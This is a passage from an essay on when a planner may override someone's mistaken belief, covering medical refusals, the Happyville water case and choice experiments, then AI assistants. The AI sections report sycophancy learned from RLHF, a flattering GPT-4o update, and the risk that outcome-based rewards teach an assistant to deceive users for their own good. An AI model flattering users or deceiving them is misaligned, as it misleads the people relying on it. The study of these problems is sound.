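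Osamu Muramoto, a doctor who has criticized the policy, reports that the Society strongly discourages members from discussing critical questions with outsiders and can expel them for it. Bock agrees that, if this is true, it casts serious doubt on how rationally members hold their beliefs, although he notes that Witnesses have defended their position in academic journals. In *Bioethics of the refusal of blood by Jehovah's Witnesses*, Muramoto recommends "rational non-interventional paternalism", in which the doctor may question the doctrine with the patient but does not act against her decision. Savulescu and Momeyer's argument also seems best read as supporting this approach, since a forced transfusion can't improve a patient's reasoning the way questions can.

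### The water in Happyville

A planner may also face a whole town that shares one mistaken belief. In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) asks readers to imagine being the town's director of environmental protection. The drinking water contains a natural contaminant, and each of the 1,000 adults thinks it may be causing the town's high cancer rate. Each is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The director has consulted the ten best risk assessors in the world, several of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer. None has found any evidence that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses. All ten would stake their reputations that it is harmless, though they add that nobody could ever prove it.

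The director has explained this to the residents repeatedly and skilfully. They distrust all government officials, so they don't believe him and are still frightened. Portney asks whether the annual benefit of removing the contaminant is $1,000,000, zero or something in between.

The case for valuing the benefit at $1,000,000 is that economists normally measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it. Suppose a treatment plant costs $600,000 a year, split equally among the town's 1,000 residents. Each resident pays $600 for something she values at $1,000, and nobody outside the town pays anything. If the director rejects the plant, he goes against the wishes of everyone he works for. Economists call the principle behind this argument *consumer sovereignty*, meaning that people are the judges of what is good for them.

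Viscusi and Gayer (2016), in *Rational Benefit Assessment for an Irrational World*, defend the answer of zero. They normally respect people's choices too, but when good evidence shows that people misjudge a risk, they measure benefits by what fully informed and rational people would choose. They adapt Portney's story to a government that can clean up only one of two waste sites. People are very afraid of site A, which is harmless, and less afraid of site B, which is dangerous. A government that goes by people's fears will clean up A and leave the danger at B.

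They also argue that governments should be consistent. When people underestimate the risks of a dangerous product, governments go by the real risk and discourage its use, so they should also go by the real risk when people overestimate it. The argument is strongest when money spent on one site is taken from another. In Happyville the residents are offering their own money, but they still don't get the reduction in cancer they are paying for, because the plant will not prevent any cases.

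Viscusi and Gayer are just as worried about planners who are too quick to see mistakes. The US Department of Transportation estimated the benefits of a set of fuel economy rules at $521 billion. Of this, $440 billion came from correcting car buyers' supposed irrationality in choosing less efficient cars. Without that part, the benefits were $81 billion and the costs $177 billion. But some buyers may have wanted a more powerful car, and the department treated this difference in taste as an error without good evidence.

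Anyone who answers "in between" can start from the fact that fear is itself a harm. A resident who lies awake worrying about cancer is worse off whether or not the water is dangerous. Officials already put a price on a day of headache or coughing, and they could price a day of fear the same way.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, give another reason by comparing two directors who both want the best for the town. The "populist" director judges what is best by the citizens' beliefs, and he may well invest in clean water. The "paternalistic" director uses his own beliefs, but he may also invest, because he has to allow for how citizens respond to his decisions. For instance, frightened residents who buy bottled water lose real money, which a water treatment plant they trusted would save them. An earlier paper, *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, found that in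 many situations the best policy depends on how far the citizens' beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Suppose each resident spends $300 a year on bottled water and would value relief from the fear at $200. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the conclusion depends on what the director counts.

| What the director counts | Annual benefit of the plant |
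|---|---|
| What residents would pay | $1,000,000 |
| Cancers prevented, according to the assessors | $0 |
| Savings on bottled water | $300,000 |
| Savings on bottled water and relief from fear | $500,000 |

A plant that costs $400,000 a year is worth building if he counts the fear and the bottled water, but not if he counts only the cancers. A plant that costs $600,000 a year is worth building only if he uses the residents' own estimate.

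If the director counts fear, though, a dummy filter would relieve it as well as a real one, at a fraction of the price, for as long as nobody found out. Few people would want a director who installed one, and residents who discovered it would be right to distrust him. The objection is to the deception, not to the claim that fear is bad. A director who counts fear should therefore look for the cheapest honest way to reduce it, which may not be a treatment plant.

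Portney's second question tests the answer that the benefit is $1,000,000. Suppose a factory caused the contamination, the residents sue it, and their willingness to pay is estimated from a survey. Would someone who put the benefit at $1,000,000 also make the factory pay $1,000,000 in damages, although the assessors found no danger? If removing the contaminant is worth that much to the residents, it shouldn't matter who pays. Anyone who hesitates probably gave the first answer because they think people may spend their own money as they like, not because they think the residents would get $1,000,000 in benefit.

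Survey answers about how much people would pay to reduce a risk may also be an unreliable measure of the benefit. *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks* surveyed people about traces of a plastics chemical, a herbicide and prescription drugs in water. Even those who weren't sure they were exposed said they would pay inordinately large sums to reduce the risk.

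### Reasonable distrust

The residents of Happyville are wrong about the water, but they may not be reasoning badly. Suppose a resident thinks it as likely as not that the contaminant is harmful. She also thinks officials always call safe water safe, and call harmful water safe 90 per cent of the time. After the director's assurance, she should put the chance of harm at

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47 per cent

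which is hardly less than before. If she thought officials called harmful water safe only 1 per cent of the time, the same assurance would reduce her estimate to about 1 per cent.

The Center for Public Integrity's *How distrust in government leads to civic engagement* describes families who struggle with their bills but, because of this kind of distrust, spend $50 to $150 or more a month on bottled water, often without needing to. The speaker insists that these families are not irrational.

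The residents want their officials to build a plant even though they disbelieve them. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, found the same combination on a larger scale. Countries where people trust each other less have more government regulation. In their model, distrust makes people want regulation, and regulation discourages trust. People in low-trust countries therefore want more government intervention even though they know the government is corrupt.

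Reasonable distrust doesn't make the contaminant any more harmful, so it gives no reason to raise the estimate of cancers prevented. It does affect what the director should do next. In Portney's story, the residents hear the assessors' findings from the director, whom they don't believe. He could ask the assessors from the campaign group to speak for themselves, or pay for a test by a laboratory that the residents choose. Until he has tried something like this, the residents have heard only his account of the evidence, so he can't say that they have rejected the evidence itself.

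### What people will do for someone who is mistaken

In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with more than 14,000 Americans to find out when ordinary people would intervene in a stranger's choice. The stranger could take a safe $4 or a gamble with equal chances of $10 and nothing. Participants knew that he had the odds wrong and was about to gamble, but would have taken the $4 if he had known the true odds. Some participants could tell him the odds, while others could only take away his choice and give him the $4.

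In the first experiment, which had 8,004 participants, about 86 per cent of those who could inform the stranger did so, but only about 32 per cent of those who could restrict him did. It made little difference whether he had miscalculated the odds or received wrong information. Republicans and other participants behaved very similarly.

No participant had both options. Those who could only restrict the stranger were therefore in the position of Mill's officer, who has no time to give a warning, and two-thirds of them let him go ahead. But the stranger was only making a bad bet over a few dollars, and people might care less about his freedom if he were about to walk onto a collapsing bridge.

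In the second experiment, some participants had to pick an option for the stranger, who got no choice either way. About 70 per cent picked the $4. The rest gave him the gamble, although they knew he would have preferred the $4. The gamble pays $5 on average, so they may have thought it was better for him. From all these results, Bartling and colleagues estimate that participants fall into three main groups:

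- About 35 per cent go by the stranger's informed preference, even if that means taking away his choice.
- About 34 per cent go by it only if he remains free to choose.
- About 18 per cent go by some other idea of what is good for him.

Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels found something similar in a laboratory experiment with students, published in 2021. According to Bartling and colleagues, the students projected their own attitudes to waiting onto other people, and often removed options they considered too impatient. Someone who prefers less money now to more later need not be mistaken about any fact. He resembles Feinberg's patient who doesn't care about the harm, and the students who removed his options were imposing their own taste.

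Both results are a warning to any planner who claims to be correcting a belief. The researchers had asked the stranger in advance what he would want if he knew the odds, so they could catch the participants who gave him the gamble. Outside a laboratory, a planner can impose his own taste while honestly believing that he is following the other person's informed preference.

### When the mistake costs other people

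Mill's man risks only his own life. Suppose instead that 600 of Happyville's residents fear the water, the other 400 believe the assessors, and the town votes to build the $600,000 plant. Each of the 400 pays $600 a year for something they don't want because of other people's mistake. A director who stops the plant to protect them is not being paternalistic, since he isn't interfering with anyone for their own good.

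Doctors and courts already treat a belief differently when acting on it would harm someone other than the believer. Bock reports that hospitals usually let adult Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood, but when Witness parents refuse a transfusion their child needs, the state takes temporary custody of the child so that doctors can give it.

This strengthens the case for interfering with a false belief, but it doesn't settle who may do so. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that knowing better, as an expert might about the water, does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. He thinks political authority needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and reasonable citizens disagree about who the experts are.

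The 400 could ask the majority the same question. Being numerous doesn't make people right, and the 600 are forcing others to bear the consequences of their mistake. Estlund answers that majority rule is easier to justify because it gives nobody more say than anyone else. He still gives knowledge a role, since he thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because democracy tends to do better than chance.

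If he is right, the director's power to stop the plant has to come from his office. A town can appoint a director to judge whether public works are needed, much as it appoints judges, because he will know more than most voters. He may then refuse the plant even though most residents want it. But if the town hired him to carry out its decisions, even many reports from the best assessors don't give him the power to refuse it.

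The same question arises for Ahlstrom-Vij's modelled democracy. His method would count the 600 as if they knew the water was safe, and the plant would lose. The method might get the facts right, but it would reverse the vote while most voters still wanted the plant, and Estlund would ask who gave the modellers that power.

Sometimes the planner can avoid the conflict. If the 600 buy filters for their own homes, they can act on their belief without making the others pay. That isn't possible with a decision such as whether to go to war, where everyone has to live with the same outcome.

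### A friend's protest and a genie's refusal

Yudkowsky thinks one friend should almost never override another. In everyday life, a helpful person should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree with. If the friend, Fred, says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are unreliable at working out what others would want and too inclined to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. He would not believe a politician who claimed to be carrying out Fred's volition while Fred protested. He accepts that society makes dangerous exceptions to the rule, such as between parents and children.

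This rule still allows the officer to stop Mill's man, who has not yet been warned and would agree once he was. It protects the Witness who has listened to her doctor and still refuses. It would also leave Nora alone if she had read the hospital's figures and didn't believe them.

Yudkowsky does not apply the rule to a very powerful AI, which he compares to a genie. Suppose Fred makes a dangerous wish. The genie tries to explain the danger, and Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back and obey. If the genie then grants the wish, Yudkowsky doesn't think that whoever gave Fred the genie has helped him. He sees little moral difference between killing someone with such a genie and shooting them, and concludes that genies and humans need different precautions.

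The genie can save Fred by doing nothing, like the doctor who won't write the prescription, and Fred is then no worse off than he was before he found the bottle. But it doesn't follow from this example that the genie may decide what Fred should have wished for and grant that instead. Yudkowsky's reasons for restraint between friends may also apply to an AI, because its predictions could be wrong and its makers could be as inclined to meddle as anyone else.

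His plan for CEV makes a similar distinction. In it, uncertainty weakens the case for acting more than the case for preventing, and an AI needs less agreement among people to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer humanity into one. If people's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory to act on, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down safely.

One way to tell preventing an act from forcing one is to look at how many options the person has left. The officer who turns the man back rules out one crossing and leaves him free to do anything else that day, including finding a boat. A doctor who gives a Jehovah's Witness a forced transfusion makes one specific thing happen to her, and she can't undo it. This difference helps answer the objection that any act can be called prevention, since a forced transfusion prevents a death.

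In the same essay, however, Yudkowsky came to doubt that CEV's starting design should include rules about how much agreement an act requires. He feared that such rules would make it too hard for people to agree on better ones later, and he wanted to include them only if they didn't have that effect. So the stricter standard for acting may not be a permanent safeguard, even in his own plan.

### What the positions share and dispute

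The case for overriding a person's choice is clearest when she is wrong about something that evidence can settle and would choose differently if she knew the truth. In such cases, the planner also goes by her values rather than his own, and tells her the truth first if there is time. Mill's bridge meets all these conditions. None of the arguments for overriding a mistaken choice applies to Feinberg's patient who knows about the harm and thinks the pleasure is worth it.

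There is much less agreement about what to do when someone hears the truth and rejects it:

- *Whether her protest ends the matter.* For Yudkowsky it does between friends. Viscusi and Gayer would still count no health benefit from the plant in Happyville, however often the residents had heard the evidence.
- *Whether her belief has to be false or only irrational.* A resident who distrusts dishonest officials can be reasonable and wrong about the water. A man who avoids the unsafe bridge because of his horoscope is irrational, but he is right to avoid it. Savulescu and Momeyer would want both to think more rationally, whereas correction applies only to the resident.
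- *How sure the planner has to be.* Mill requires certain danger before anyone uses force. Viscusi and Gayer ask for systematic, well-documented evidence of a bias in the particular setting. Yudkowsky's standard varies with how much the planner wants to do.
- *Who decides whether the conditions hold.* The officer can show the man the rotten planks as soon as he has pulled him back, and the man can then judge for himself whether the officer was right. The director of Happyville has nothing comparable to show people who don't believe his experts, so Estlund's question about who put him in charge is much harder to avoid.

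## How AI systems treat mistaken users and raters

Companies that build AI assistants have to deal with false beliefs held by both the people whose ratings train an assistant and the people who later use it. Assistants have learned from ratings to agree with false beliefs they should have questioned, and they have also corrected false beliefs that a user only asked them to note.

### How a rater's mistake gets into the reward

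Most developers train assistants partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard method, which has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. A separate program, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
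3. Developers train the assistant to give higher-scoring answers, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model usually relies on this formula:

chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose a user asks whether to take an antibiotic for a cold. Answer A recommends one, and answer B explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses. All 100 raters want whatever will help, but 70 of them think antibiotics cure colds, so they choose A. The formula fits the raters' choices if A's score is 0.85 higher than B's.

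Training can then enlarge the mistake. In the simplest mathematical model, training multiplies the odds of answer A by e^(0.85k), where k is how strongly developers push the assistant towards high scores. An assistant that gave the two answers equally often before this training will give A 70 per cent of the time when k is 1 and 93 per cent when k is 3. Some developers also keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers, so the reward model's training data leave out the disagreement of the other 30 raters.

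If the raters had known the truth, all 100 would have chosen B. But a score doesn't record why people preferred an answer, so developers can't later correct the belief while keeping the desire to get well. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard method treats disagreement between raters as random error around a judgement they all share. That works for occasional slips, but the 70 raters all err in the same direction, so hiring more people like them would make the score more precise without correcting it.

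Besides learning a single falsehood, the assistant can learn *sycophancy*, the more general habit of agreeing with users against the facts. Raters hold many different false beliefs across thousands of questions, but their favourite answers all agree with the rater. A reward model that learns this pattern will give high scores to agreement itself. The assistant will then tell one user that antibiotics cure colds and another that they don't, depending on what each seems to think.

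Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this pattern in a large set of human ratings, where matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred an answer. They also asked assistants that had answered correctly whether they were sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The problem has also appeared in a newer model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

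In *Position*, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan doubt that professional raters would solve the problem. When a question is beyond a rater's expertise, she may judge an answer by how fluent, confident and long it is. Developers could ask doctors to rate answers about antibiotics, but they would need experts for every subject raters might be wrong about.

### What people ask for and what they choose

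Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49 per cent of answers. The next most common, a group of qualities that included helpfulness and friendliness, appeared in 23 per cent. People wrote only about 40 words each, so those who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

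The researchers then looked at a random sample of 50 conversations in which people compared answers from AI models. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 of the responses they examined contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, a user chose the answer with the most mistakes.

Two cases can't show how often this happens, and nobody knows whether those users chose the answers because of the mistakes or for another reason, such as a clearer style. But the cases do show that someone who sincerely asks for the truth can still reward an error she doesn't notice. Knowledge helped one user, an expert on Italian comics, who kept testing a model until he caught it inventing things. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda, so training a model on his ratings would have made its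 answers to him worse.

People may also ask for qualities that conflict. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate. Someone who wants an assistant to be both kind and truthful might choose differently if she knew that increasing one could reduce the other.

### Rating later, or asking a different question

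One remedy is to let people rate an answer after they have seen its results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advised customers in a simulated shop. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings can score well by letting a customer believe that a television has a feature it lacks. *RLHS* first used a language model to simulate what would happen after the purchase, and the rating took that outcome into account.

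Training on immediate ratings made customers happier with the advice but left them worse off. Training on the later ratings reduced this problem. In an online study with real people, the chatbots trained on later ratings were better at helping users achieve their goals and received higher satisfaction ratings.

Collecting a later rating works for a television because the buyer soon discovers the missing feature. It would not work for antibiotics taken for a cold, because most colds clear up within about a week. Someone who takes an antibiotic will usually recover and may credit the pills, so her later rating would be as mistaken as her first. To learn from outcomes whether antibiotics help, developers would have to compare people who took them with similar people who didn't.

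Rating by outcomes can also reward deception. Kazeev and Phan point out that exaggerating how well a treatment works can make patients more likely to keep taking it. If developers reward only the patients' health, an assistant may learn to exaggerate. Unlike a sycophantic assistant, it would deceive people for their own good rather than to please them.

Another remedy is to ask raters what they would prefer if a particular belief were false, much as Feinberg's doctor might ask her patient. Suppose 65 of the 70 raters who chose answer A say they would choose B if antibiotics did nothing for colds. Developers could then count 95 votes for B and 5 for A, and B would score about 2.9 higher than A.

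Kazeev and Phan consider this better than counting immediate choices, but only a partial solution, because people's existing opinions can influence their answers. The method also requires someone to choose which belief to ask about and to know that it is false. If developers asked the 30 well-informed raters what they would want if antibiotics did cure colds, many would choose A, and counting those answers would reintroduce the error.

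### When a model corrects a belief it should only report

A user might ask an assistant to write down what she believes about her illness for her doctor. If she thinks antibiotics cure colds, the assistant should record that so her doctor learns about the misunderstanding. The assistant may also tell her that the belief is false.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) uses 13,000 questions to test how well language models distinguish facts from beliefs. In one part, a user says she believes something and then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is always yes, even if the belief is false.

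The group's later paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports results for 24 models. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when the user's belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

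Models did much better when a false belief was someone else's than when it was the user's. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that the newer models in the study averaged 95 per cent for another person's false belief but 62.6 per cent for the user's own. These models could therefore understand that people believe false things.

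The test included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2 Flash, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. Their makers have since replaced these models. A newer study, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), covers ten models that anyone can download, including some from the Qwen 3.5 family. It leaves out the leading commercial models, so it can't show whether they still make the mistake.

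Nguyen and Salim tried 18 ways of stating a belief. With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often about true beliefs than about false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were right 14 points more often when the claim was false. This reversal fits the same explanation, because a person who doubts a true claim is mistaken, and the models were again less likely to confirm a mistaken user's attitude.

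The researchers suspected that the models were answering whether the claim was true instead of the question they were asked, so they added an instruction that either required or forbade checking the fact. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers when the claim was false.

| What the user says | No added instruction | Must check the fact | Must not check the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
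| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

Since one sentence made such a difference, much of the failure came from misreading the task rather than being unable to do it. "Do I believe that?" is an odd question, and many people would also take it as a request for reassurance. But as Nguyen and Salim recognize, telling an assistant never to check facts would be a poor general solution, because it could also suppress corrections that people need.

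The researchers also tried reducing the attention that models paid to the claim while answering. In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of correct answers about users' false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent. Its accuracy in identifying the same claims as false fell only slightly, from 83 to 80 per cent. Acknowledging a belief and judging its truth therefore seem partly separable, although the method improved most of the other models only a little.

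This failure matters for the whole correction procedure because a planner needs a person's current beliefs to work out their informed preference. If an assistant replaces Fred's belief about the boxes with the truth too early, it will not be able to explain why he is asking for box A, and it may infer that he wants an empty box.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in 2024. That version said assistants should inform people without trying to change their minds. For example, if a user says that the Earth is flat and doesn't want to argue about it, the assistant should mention that scientists disagree and then move on. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 revision of the Model Spec with the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026.

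| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | Give the same facts however the user phrases the question, and don't flatter | Say plainly what clear evidence shows, and don't tell even white lies |
| Respecting autonomy | Point out when a plan conflicts with the user's goals, then respect the decision | Voice concerns, then respect people's choices about their own lives |
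| Not steering users | Never pursue an agenda of the assistant's own | Protect independent thinking, and avoid any influence the assistant would not want to disclose |

The two documents agree on most of this. In the terms of Fred's boxes, both companies favour informing a user over overriding him. Under either set of rules, an assistant could tell de Font-Reaulx's misinformed smoker the truth about the risk. It should not invent a shortage of cigarettes to keep him from buying any, and it should leave the decision to him if he still wants to smoke after hearing the evidence.

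Anthropic's further reason for restraint is that one model talks to a very large number of people. An assistant that pushes its opinions too hard could therefore make a whole society's opinions more alike, while a doctor with the same habit affects only her own patients.

Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI's rules already opposed sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Halpern and colleagues also note that written principles don't avoid the problem of combining people's preferences. Somebody has to choose the principles and decide which one prevails when they conflict.

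Users may also disagree about whether an assistant should correct them. In the survey by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 18 per cent objected to assistants that are biased or try to influence people, and many of them wanted to make their own decisions. Correcting such a person's factual mistake does influence her, but if the assistant stays silent, she will base her decision on the mistake.

### Accuracy as a fixed floor

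Kazeev and Phan want firmer limits. They argue that developers should train an AI to be competent, meaning good at solving the user's actual problem, but only within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An AI may adapt to people's cultures and values in many ways within these constraints. If it can't solve a problem without breaking one of them, it should refuse.

Suppose an assistant can get Nora to accept her safe treatment by telling her that the risk is zero, when it is 1 per cent. A large enough benefit to her health could justify the lie if developers weighed honesty against it, but not if they treated honesty as a constraint. Kazeev and Phan explicitly apply the constraint to lies told for someone's own good. The assistant may still choose what to emphasize and when to say it, as an honest doctor does.

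That leaves a lot of room for steering. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, cites Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the figures are equivalent. An assistant could therefore change Nora's choice without saying anything false. To find out whether it had, someone would have to check whether she would make the same choice after hearing the figures presented both ways.

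The floor also has exceptions. An assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not make up a testimonial. If a law requires an assistant to leave something out, the assistant should omit as little as possible and, where it can, tell people that it left something out. Kazeev and Phan accept these compromises because they expect users to abandon an assistant that lectures them about every exaggeration.

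### A limit on making errors worse

Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint that they call *epistemic integrity*. It covers every factual belief that influences what a person wants:

expected error in the belief after the next step ≤ error in the belief now

A step is one exchange with the AI. For beliefs about probabilities, error could be the squared distance between what the person believes and what the evidence supports. Nora puts the risk at 30 per cent when it is 1 per cent, so her error is 0.29² = 0.084. Suppose an assistant's explanation has an 80 per cent chance of bringing her estimate down to 5 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of alarming her so much that it rises to 60 per cent. Her expected error is

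0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.59² = 0.071

which is less than 0.084, so the assistant may go ahead. If the chance of alarming her were 30 per cent, the expected error would be 0.106, and the assistant would have to find a better explanation or say nothing.

The constraint applies to each belief separately, so an assistant can't make up for one falsehood by teaching someone ten truths. The constraint also applies at every step, which could be too strict. A chemistry teacher may start with a simplified picture of the atom that gives students some false ideas, then correct those ideas a month later. An AI tutor under this constraint might have to avoid such lessons.

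The constraint is weak in that an assistant can comply by saying nothing to the smoker, which leaves his error as it was. Kanwal and Tran say that a system may also help reduce errors where reliable evidence is available, but they don't require it to. They urge caution where the evidence is limited.

A second constraint in their framework, *bounded influence*, limits how much and how quickly an AI may change what people want:

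distance between preferences with the AI and preferences under a baseline ≤ a fixed limit

A separate limit caps the total of these distances over time. The two constraints can conflict. In the American survey experiment on inequality, for example, facts about the estate tax greatly increased support for raising it. An AI that gave everyone this information would reduce their errors but might exceed its limit on influence.

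Whether the AI has changed people's preferences would depend on the baseline. It has changed them a great deal if the baseline is people who hear nothing about the tax, but hardly at all if it is people who learn the same facts from a good teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education but leave the general choice open.

### The pluralist reply

Pluralists think AI should reflect people's different values and outlooks instead of one standard that its developers choose. They can point out that people who ask for truthfulness mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some wanted expert consensus and some wanted reliable sources. Others wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. A fixed standard of accuracy would favour some of these ideas of truth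 over others. The researchers suggest that developers consider adapting models to different values and giving a more diverse group of people a say in governing the models.

Kazeev and Phan anticipate the objection that their constraints come from a particular, largely Western tradition. They admit this, but reply that accuracy depends on how the world is, not on what a population prefers. Antibiotics don't work against cold viruses, for example, even in places where most people think they do.

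This is a good answer for antibiotics. An assistant can meet different people's wishes by showing one user the medical consensus and another the original studies, without telling either that antibiotics will help. It is less useful when people disagree about what counts as evidence, or about a belief that no benchmark could score, such as Ruth's. An assistant can leave such a belief alone without endorsing it.

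Pluralists are also right to worry about who decides which questions are factual. Developers could label a disputed moral view as an error, or a well-established fact as one opinion among many. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers publish their standards with reasons and let researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge them. That would open these decisions to criticism, although developers might still have the final say.

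### Whether the assistant knows better

All these rules and proposals assume that the assistant is right and the person is wrong. The 2025 study of beliefs partly supports this. Science Media Centre Spain reports that the newest models tested were more than 90 per cent reliable at telling true statements from false ones. In the 2026 study by Nguyen and Salim, which used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B judged about 81 per cent of claims correctly and Qwen 3.5 9B about 85 per cent. The claims were clearly true or false, and larger models would probably do better.

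An assistant can be right about most claims and still be wrong in most of its disagreements with users. Suppose users tell it 1,000 beliefs, of which 900 are true, and it correctly judges 85 per cent of the true ones and 85 per cent of the false ones. It will challenge 85 of the 100 false beliefs and 135 of the 900 true ones, so about 61 per cent of its challenges will be mistaken.

| Share of users' beliefs that are true | Share of claims the assistant judges correctly | Share of its corrections that are wrong |
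|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 85 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 99 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 85 per cent | 15 per cent |

The assumption that the AI knows better is therefore safest on subjects where people are often wrong. The AI dialogues about conspiracy theories are a good example, because the researchers chose people who believed such theories. The assumption is much less safe when people describe their own jobs, towns or symptoms, which they usually get right.

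An assistant could avoid many bad corrections if it could detect when it was likely to be wrong. A model is *calibrated* if the claims it makes with 90 per cent confidence are true 90 per cent of the time. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research suggesting that models are well calibrated after their initial training but often become overconfident when developers turn them into assistants. Many people in their survey wanted an AI that admits when it isn't sure.

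The usual way of scoring models may contribute to the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that tests which count only correct answers reward guessing. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its 2025 models on a set of hard factual questions. o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. A small version of GPT-5 got 22 per cent right but declined to answer about half the questions, so it got only 26 per cent wrong. A test that counted only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many mistakes.

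Even good calibration on a general test isn't enough, because the assistant corrects people only when it disagrees with them. The model that judged 85 per cent of claims correctly was right in only 39 per cent of its disagreements. The assistant should therefore treat the user's belief as evidence, and give it more weight when the user probably knows the subject, as the expert on Italian comics did.

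Users can check some corrections themselves if the assistant gives its sources. This won't help a user who regards accurate replies about vaccines as propaganda, or anyone whose source repeats a popular error. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that the conversations contained false statistics that even reputable reference works sometimes repeat. They allowed up to 30 minutes to check each claim, far longer than most users would spend.

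Developers could check far more corrections than any user, but they would be judging their own product. A more convincing test would have independent experts decide who was right in a random sample of factual disagreements between an assistant and its users, without knowing which side the assistant had taken. The experts would need to report results separately for each subject, since an assistant could be right in nearly all its disagreements about medicine and wrong in most about local history.
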